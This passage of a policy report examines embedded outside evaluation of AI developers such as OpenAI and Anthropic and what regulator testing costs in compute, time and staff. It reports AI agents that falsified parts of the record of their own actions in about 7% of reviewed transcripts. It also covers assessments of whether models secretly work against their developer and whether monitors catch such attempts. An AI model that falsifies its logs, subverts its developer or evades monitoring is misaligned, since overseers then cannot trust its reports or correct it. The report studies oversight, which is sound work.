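Still, the review had large gaps. The evaluators could not query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the company's own investigation, and its planned fixes. METR thinks a full investigation should also establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. That could take weeks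 or months, according to The Decoder.

Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have had less than seven minutes to read each extremely long transcript. Wijk and colleagues therefore handed much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues point out in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that such tools need evaluation themselves.

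In about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, agents had also falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Even an honest company can therefore hand over misleading logs, so a regulator that obtains logs by legal order has to check them too.

### The four assessors at OpenAI

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups for the first phase of its programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also said the programme supports its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which include independent assessments of its safety controls.

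The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length. Each group has a different assignment.

| Assessor | Question | Main materials | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models secretly work against their developer, and would the safeguards detect it? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of interventions in training, monitoring systems | Two reports |
| METR | Did OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run produce misbehaviour that its tests and monitors missed? | Checkpoints, samples of the model's attempts at tasks, monitoring records from that run | Findings, after OpenAI's redactions |
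| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests, and what do they leave out? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents | No results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals show about problems during training? | Internal models and systems | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, is a sensible place for METR to look, since a model can learn there that cheating works. METR can set its own priorities within that one run. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this is less than METR had proposed. METR's October proposal asked for employee-like access to code and infrastructure, including training code, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI and METR have also provisionally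 agreed on a second, broader assessment of the company's monitoring, but not on its scope.

Transluce has about six weeks for the first assessment. A second, lasting about eight weeks in early 2027, is meant to include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. This information may be the most useful part of the programme for a regulator, because it could show whether a bad result ever delays a release.

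Apollo has the largest assignment for which OpenAI and the assessor have given details. By its own account, it will have a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. It will examine four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI;
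- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models had made five separate attempts. If OpenAI's monitors catch 90% of attempts, at least one would almost certainly have raised an alarm. If they catch only 10%, the chance that all five went unnoticed is $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so a clean record is very weak evidence that no attempts were made. Apollo will cover both claims in its second report, after a first on training incentives.

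OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it could not assess.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap, but if the logs are missing and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined and how this limits its conclusions, so readers may not learn what was in dispute.

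This rule has some merit, because employees can be wrong and a published rumour is hard to correct. But it helps least when the company has kept poor records, since that is when an evaluator most needs to rely on what people tell her.

### How far this falls short of the pledge

Critics focused on access to staff. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. If someone else approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the company's internal messaging system.

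Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, adds that OpenAI in many cases approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. thezvi welcomes the programme but argues that an embedded evaluator's main job is to check whether a company follows its own safety practices, and that none of the four assignments covers this.

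The assignments also leave out one of the white paper's three minimum subjects. As OpenAI describes them, none is mainly about the restrictions on its agents, which failed in July. Evaluating those restrictions would include checking whether a test environment is really sealed off from the internet.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also criticised the terms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. According to thezvi, the three were ostensibly dismissed for inappropriately sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, employees who know of them may be more careful about what they tell an assessor.

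OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

The critics have the stronger argument about the promise. OpenAI could have defined "employee-like" without an industry standard, by saying which of its employees' permissions the assessors would lack and why. The programme is still a large increase in effort. If Apollo's six people work full time, they will spend about 24 person-months at OpenAI, whereas METR's pilot at Anthropic took less than one.

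Anthropic's stated commitment is stronger. Amodei promised an outside review team "ongoing access", with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. The work made public that autumn was more modest. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October and one on automated research on 5 November. The reviews are useful checks on Anthropic's reasoning, but METR's list of its work up to that date contains no second embedded assessment at Anthropic after the March pilot. A permanent team might be working there but not yet have published anything. Until such a team reports, the pledge is hard to compare with OpenAI's narrower but more specific terms.

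### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

The industry takes a fairly limited view of outside assessments. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, describes them in *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* as a way to confirm a company's claims, build confidence in those claims and supplement the company's expertise. A regulator must also be able to find that a claim is false and make the company act on that finding.

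METR shows how far an evaluator can go towards financial independence. It is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers for assessments such as the Hugging Face review. METR says its supporters include several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in commitments made over the previous six months. That is a little less than the Institute's annual budget, though the commitments may cover more than a year.

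Even so, METR depends on developers in other ways. The Hugging Face investigators used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. They also wrote that METR relies on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, but their admission is the best available evidence that refusing a fee isn't enough to establish an evaluator's independence, because evaluators value access more than money.

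The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thezvi says Goodfire turned the idea down. Goodfire's work looks more like consulting than inspection because its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a regulator should not count it as an independent check.

In all these cases the developer picks the evaluator, and that choice matters even if every evaluator is honest, because evaluators have different expertise. A company worried about its network security could invite only experts on model internals, who could write accurate and favourable reports that don't cover network security.

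Publication rights have varied from one engagement to the next, all of them with OpenAI:

- In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026).
- In the Hugging Face review, OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether anything important was missing. They quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 word for word in public.
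- After a three-week review of OpenAI's agent monitoring, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report and published a broad summary. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

In the third case, OpenAI told the evaluators that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. The public and any regulator that reads only the summary are therefore relying on the company's claim.

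A developer may have a legal reason to keep such reports short. Charnock and colleagues warn that courts can force evaluators to hand over their records, and cite an American case in which the bank Capital One had to produce a consultant's report on a data breach. According to ITPro, California sued OpenAI in the same week as the announcement, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A company facing such a lawsuit is unlikely to want more weaknesses written down. The white paper also mentions exit clauses that would let a developer withdraw before publication, so the reports that were published would tend to be reassuring.

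A regulator can avoid part of this problem without embedding anyone. It needs the full report much more than the public does, and the developer has a copy. The EU's AI Office could probably ask for the 61-page document in a formal request for information, whatever OpenAI and the evaluators had agreed about publication. The Office would then know which weaknesses to test when it next demanded access to a model.

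### Few groups, many roles

METR took part in all three of the early embedded reviews: the Anthropic pilot, the monitoring review at OpenAI and the Hugging Face investigation. It is also one of OpenAI's four assessors, tests models before release, gives the AI Office technical assistance and has a partnership with Britain's Institute. A regulator that wanted a second opinion on METR's findings would have few other evaluators to ask. Charnock and colleagues expect that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-release tests to embedded work, so pre-release testing could become weaker for a while.

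The overlap also complicates the Commission's power to appoint outside experts, because anyone with recent experience inside OpenAI or Anthropic has probably had the kind of contract the Commission must weigh. Rotating evaluators would help, and so would a waiting period before they can work for a company they have assessed or for its competitors. American law imposes a one-year wait on certain senior bank examiners. But both measures are harder to apply when only a few dozen people can do the work, and a long wait might put off good candidates.

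### Private audits under public rules

Lawmakers could leave the evaluators private but take some decisions away from the companies. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a framework with 47 co-authors published in January 2026, sets out four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. According to MINT Research, it comes from AVERI, an organisation led by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. The levels range from a system audit of limited duration to continuous verification that would hold up even if someone were trying to deceive the auditor.

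Levels like these let lawmakers and insurers specify how much confidence they want instead of asking vaguely for an "independent audit". OpenAI's first phase would probably be towards the lower end, since its assessments last weeks or months and assessors must rely on the company to show them the relevant material. The Hugging Face records suggest that assessments at the top level would have to guard against deception by the models as well as by their developer.

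An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. This comes closer to checking whether a company does what it says, which critics found missing at OpenAI. However, the developer still hires the auditor, and a company that takes large risks can get a good report if its framework is weak.

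Under California's SB 53, the state gets information more directly. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The developer writes both the assessment and the summary. An embedded evaluator could give the state a reason to trust these documents if she is allowed to tell officials when a summary leaves something out.

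The AI Office will hold an online workshop on embedded evaluation in January 2027. Its questions include whether a regulator should grade evaluators publicly, how to credit experience that confidentiality agreements keep secret, and who should settle disputes when an evaluator wants to widen an assessment. The European Commission also asks whether evaluators should see models that a company uses only internally and be notified of new training methods. Access to internal models would let evaluators examine systems that the AI Office probably cannot examine on its own.

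The Commission especially welcomes proposals from people who have carried out embedded evaluations or plan to soon. They know what works, but they depend on developers for their next engagement and may hesitate to propose terms that developers would refuse.

The workshop could have legal consequences under the EU's Code of Practice, which often expects signatories to meet at least the state of the art. If the AI Office decides that embedded evaluation is the state of the art for some risks, a signatory that gave outside evaluators only an interface would have to explain why that was enough. The Office would then have some influence over the terms of access, even if the company still chose and paid the evaluators.

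## What an evaluation costs in computing power, time and staff

A regulator can test a leading model's hacking ability through an interface for less than it would pay one specialist over two months. Hiring the specialist is harder than funding the test. A regulator that saves money by limiting computing power may get a misleadingly low score, because many models do better when they can work on a task for longer.

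### The price of a test through an interface

Developers charge for interface access by the token, or word-piece. The cost of a test is therefore

$$\text{cost} = \text{tasks} \times \text{attempts per task} \times \text{tokens per attempt} \times \text{price per token}.$$

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published most of the inputs to this formula. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave models five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI also ran its full set of 96 tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens.

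The price per token is harder to estimate because developers charge three different rates. They charge the most for output, less for text the model is processing for the first time, and very little for text it has already processed, which is stored in a cache. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so nearly all the tokens in a long task are cached. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives all three prices for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

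| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 96 | AISI |
| Attempts per task | 5 | Assumed, as in AISI's 70-task test |
| Tokens per attempt | 50 million | AISI's limit |
| Total tokens | 24 billion | Arithmetic |
| Share cached, new input, output | 97%, 2%, 1% | Assumed |
| Price per million of each | $0.20, $8, $40 | TecAdmin |
| Average price per million | $0.75 | Arithmetic |
| Cost of the test | About $18,000 | Arithmetic |

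The assumed token shares give a cost fairly close to a real bill. At the Claude Opus 5 prices listed in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), 100 million tokens in these proportions would cost about $84. AISI puts the cost of a run of that length at roughly $85 for two earlier Opus models.

Small changes in the shares affect the cost, though. If 3% of the tokens were output instead of 1%, the test would cost about $37,000. If every token were priced as output, it would cost $960,000. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* corrects an estimate that priced every token this way and put each of AISI's attempts with Mythos Preview at $12,500. With the shares in the table, and cached text at a tenth of the price of new input, an attempt would cost about $420.

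The $18,000 is also calculated as if every attempt used its full allowance, but many end early because the model succeeds. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 each, the 480 runs in the example would cost $4,800.

Any such estimate goes out of date quickly. According to Woolf, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% about a month after announcing it. The same test would have cost about $40,000 at the prices on OpenAI's September page *GPT-6 Astra*, mostly because OpenAI charged $1 per million cached tokens.

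A full evaluation covers more than hacking. Suppose a regulator tests five subjects, each on the public model, a version that does not refuse requests, and a fine-tuned version. If each of the 15 tests costs as much as the hacking test, the total is between $72,000 and $270,000 per release.

### How the token limit changes the score

The regulator could cut the cost of the hacking test by 95%, saving at most about $17,000, by lowering the limit from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million. But the test would then miss much of what the strongest models can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a leading model limited to 2.5 million tokens can complete hacking tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With 50 million tokens, it can complete tasks that take roughly 14 hours at the same success rate. No model completed AISI's simulated company network, "The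 Last Ones", with fewer than 30 million tokens.

On AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the limit $T$ raised the success rate $s$ by about the same number of percentage points:

$$s(T) \approx s(T_0) + b\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{T}{T_0}\right).$$

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, so $b$, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. If a regulator treated 20% as the danger line, the model would cross it at about 14 million tokens, and a regulator that stopped testing at 2 million would wrongly clear it. Raising the success rate from 30% by another 5.4 points would take 50 million more tokens per attempt, and the next 5.4 points would take 100 million more.

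How much extra tokens improve a score depends on the benchmark. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured the gain from exceeding the token limits that evaluators normally set. On FrontierMath, which tests advanced mathematics, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on average, though the gain varied widely between models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark where evaluators already allow up to 16 million tokens, going to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, which tests medical answers, showed almost no gain.

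AISI suggests that more tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an attack. A regulator can therefore save money by limiting tokens more safely in tests of medical advice than in tests of hacking. None of the seven benchmarks measures help with biological weapons, so the regulator would have to find the right token limit for those tests itself.

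The evaluator also has to decide what to tell the model during the test. In half of their main runs, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, repeated answers raised the score by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 points without it. A test that gives the model more feedback than a real attacker would have can overstate the danger. A hacker finds out at once whether an attack has worked, but someone following instructions for making a toxin may not.

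An evaluator can use one long run to see how the score depends on the token limit, by checking the model's score after 2.5 million or 10 million tokens. If the score is still rising when the run ends, it is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve. AISI is trying to find the smallest limit that gives an informative result, and to predict the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones.

Longer tasks will make such shortcuts more valuable. According to AISI, an agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on one that takes a person a week. At $0.75 per million tokens, one attempt that used 2 billion would cost $1,500, and five attempts at each of 50 such tasks would cost $375,000.

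### A real bill, with the failures included

Few organisations publish what they spent on failed attempts, but Epoch AI, a research organisation, did so in September 2026 for a mathematics test. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes the test's 68 unsolved problems, which AI systems must prove or disprove in a form a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

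In Epoch's first test of five models, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. One model's run cost roughly $20,000, so all five would have cost about $100,000. Epoch then ran Astra again with larger budgets and different agent software. That raised Astra's total to five solved problems, and the combined cost of all its attempts to more than $220,000.

Every successful attempt at the three additional problems cost more than $300, so all of them would have exceeded the original limit. The successful attempts at all five problems cost less than $5,400 in total. More than 97% of the money was spent on failed attempts.

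For an earlier success, OpenAI said that the tokens behind ten solved problems would have cost about $2,000, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra*. One of its researchers added that the company had also tried other major problems without success. A developer could similarly give a regulator a low figure for the cost of drawing out a dangerous ability, or a selective list of failures to show that the ability is absent. The regulator should ask how many attempts the developer made in total and how much it spent on each.

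Epoch's results also show why one attempt per task isn't enough. Astra solved two of the problems in only one of three attempts each. If its true success rate on such a problem is one in three, a single attempt misses the ability 67% of the time, and five attempts miss it 13% of the time.

Even the larger budget was not enough to show what AI could do with these problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, many of them in a set of proofs released by OpenAI. A newer model, more computing power or human help could explain the difference.

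### Hardware for testing with the weights

A regulator with its own copy of a model pays for processors instead of tokens. Developers rarely publish the size of closed models, so this estimate assumes an open model with 1.05 trillion weights of one byte each, running on processors with 141 GB of memory each. The weights fill 1,050 GB, so the regulator needs at least eight processors. That leaves only 78 GB for the text the model is working on, so running many long tasks at once would require more processors.

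Full fine-tuning takes far more memory, because every weight can change. A common method needs about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a more precise copy, and eight for two running averages that steady the training. The total is 16,800 GB, which is the combined memory of about 120 processors.

Low-rank fine-tuning is much cheaper. The evaluator leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to each table of weights. If $W$ is a table with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, she replaces it with

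$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. She trains only $r(d+k)$ numbers instead of $dk$. With $d = k = 8{,}000$ and $r = 16$, that is 256,000 numbers instead of 64 million, or 0.4%.

| Use of the model | Assumed memory per weight | Total memory | Minimum processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a compressed copy | Half a byte | 525 GB | 4 |
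| Running the original | 1 byte | 1,050 GB | 8 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | 1 byte, plus 16 for each added number | 1,117 GB | 8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 bytes | 16,800 GB | 120 |

All the processor counts leave out working memory, so in practice low-rank fine-tuning would need perhaps 16 processors. At an assumed rent of $3 per processor per hour, 16 processors would cost about $32,000 for four weeks, and 120 would cost about $8,600 a day. Fine-tuning may not take many days, since 16 or fewer training steps recovered the hidden knowledge in the unlearning experiment, although the model was small.

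Methods that need less computing power give weaker evidence in some cases. A compressed copy may behave slightly differently from the model that customers use. If low-rank fine-tuning fails to bring back a dangerous ability, full fine-tuning might still succeed.

Studying activations mostly requires storage. Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each produces 8,000 two-byte numbers for every token. Saving all of them for a million tokens takes almost a terabyte, but saving one layer takes 16 GB. Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection probes did nearly as well with one layer as with many, so a regulator testing for lies could save just one.

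The regulator could also avoid buying or renting processors by working on the developer's machines. For a single evaluation this is usually cheaper, because the regulator does not have to run and secure its own cluster. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting the burden on the developer's engineers by having the company appoint one person to coordinate the evaluation, as companies in other industries do.

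### How many people it takes

Test engineers build the tasks and the agent software, and work out why a model got stuck. Domain specialists, such as virologists, judge whether an answer would help an attacker. Interpretability researchers study the model's internals and can usually fine-tune the model too. Security staff protect the weights and the regulator's unpublished tests. Lawyers write the demand for access and defend it in court.

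A team of six might include two engineers, two domain specialists, one interpretability researcher and one security engineer, and share its lawyers with other teams. Apollo's assignment at OpenAI, which involved six people for four months, is a useful guide to staffing. That is 24 person-months, so one such assessment a year at each of ten developers would take 240 person-months, or 20 full-time people.

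Releases add to this. Assume that a team of six also spends one month on each important new model, which is close to the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice. With $D$ developers and $r$ important releases per developer each year, the number of full-time people is

$$S = \frac{D\,(24 + 6r)}{12}.$$

| Developers | No release tests | 2 releases each | 4 releases each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
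| 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| 15 | 30 | 45 | 60 |

These numbers are based on everyone working on evaluations for twelve months a year. With ten productive months, they rise by a fifth. They also exclude managers, lawyers and staff who read developers' reports or answer complaints. The EU's unit A3, with about 37 people for all its duties, could not staff the case of ten developers with four releases each. Lawfare reports that Pour Demain recommends 160 people. That would be enough for the largest case and leave 100 for other work, so the recommendation seems reasonable.

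The busiest weeks also require more staff than annual averages suggest. Between 9 and 18 November 2026, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released seven distinct models, according to TecAdmin's list. Testing all seven at once would take 42 people. Testing only the most capable model from each company would take 24, but the regulator would have to test the smaller models later.

A shorter test saves less labour than it seems to, because someone has to write the tasks beforehand. A team that gets a week with a model needs to have prepared for much longer than that. Two of Epoch's 72-hour attempts, run one after the other, would also take up six days of that week.

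Assuming each person costs $150,000 a year, including overheads, a 24-person-month assessment costs $300,000 in staff, and 40 people cost $6 million a year. The tokens for 40 releases, at $72,000 to $270,000 each, would cost between $3 million and $11 million, so a regulator that ran every test on every release could spend more on computing than on salaries. Running fewer tests on minor updates would cut this cost but risk missing an update that matters.

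### Where the money and people could come from

The AI industry could pay for evaluations. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission charges the largest online platforms an annual supervision fee of up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income. The same formula would raise nothing from an AI developer that makes a loss. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies instead pay 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. Each company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. At $150,000 per person, $10 million would pay for 66 people, more than the largest number in the table.

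An independent non-profit would run this fund, and would choose and pay the assessors. No developer could then punish a critical assessor by hiring another one. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing it and earning millions from it in consulting fees. But companies that can stop contributing would still have influence over the whole fund, so a compulsory fee would be safer. Either way, the budget would fall if AI spending fell, even though models already in use would still need supervision.

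A regulator's evaluation budget would be more useful if it could pay higher salaries. Paying 20 specialists $200,000 more each would cost $4 million a year, but a regulator tied to civil-service pay scales can't decide to do that on its own. Higher pay would also attract people from AI companies, who may still own shares in their former employer that they can't yet sell. The regulator would have to bar them from evaluating that company's models, which are the ones they know best.

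In a secondment, another organisation lends the regulator a specialist for a year or two and often keeps paying her salary. This avoids the problems of low pay scales and slow hiring. But she expects to return to her employer, so a specialist on loan from a developer has a reason to evaluate it leniently. Universities and other governments' institutes are better sources. The regulator also loses the specialist's knowledge when she leaves, unless permanent staff have worked alongside her.

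Governments can save more by sharing tests. If three regulators each covered the same ten developers, with two releases per developer, they would need 90 people in total, while a joint programme would need 30 and some coordinators. The British and American institutes have jointly evaluated Kimi K3, a Chinese model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An international network that includes the EU, Britain, the United States, Japan and South Korea is developing common methods, according to Lawfare.

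Kimi K3 was an easy case because its developer publishes the weights. For a closed model, each government would need the developer's permission or a legal right to share what it learned. A regulator that relied on a partner's tests would be left without them if the partner withdrew for political reasons. A mistake in a shared test would mislead every member, though each could reduce that risk by repeating a few of the tests itself.

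AI agents could do some of the work that regulators cannot find staff for. McFadyen and colleagues already used a small OpenAI model to mark answers on two benchmarks. Agents could save even more time by reading transcripts. At an hour each, the 480 transcripts in the hacking test would take one person about three months to read, whereas agents could read them overnight.

But staff must check the agents' work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face attack often found agents unreliable. If staff reread 60 randomly chosen transcripts that an agent had passed as harmless and find no problems, they can be 95% confident, by the same formula as for rare behaviours, that fewer than 5% of the transcripts it passed contain one. This check takes 60 hours instead of 480. For a very rare but serious problem, 5% is too high, and staff would have to read many more transcripts. Even if agents did half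 the work, a regulator overseeing ten developers with two releases each would need 15 people.

The best agents also come from the companies that the regulator supervises. If the regulator uses a developer's own model to read the transcripts of its evaluation, the developer could learn what the regulator is looking for, and the model might miss the same problems as the model under test. Using a competitor's model would send one company's confidential records to another. An open model on the regulator's own processors avoids both problems, but it may be worse at reading transcripts, and the regulator would need staff to run it.
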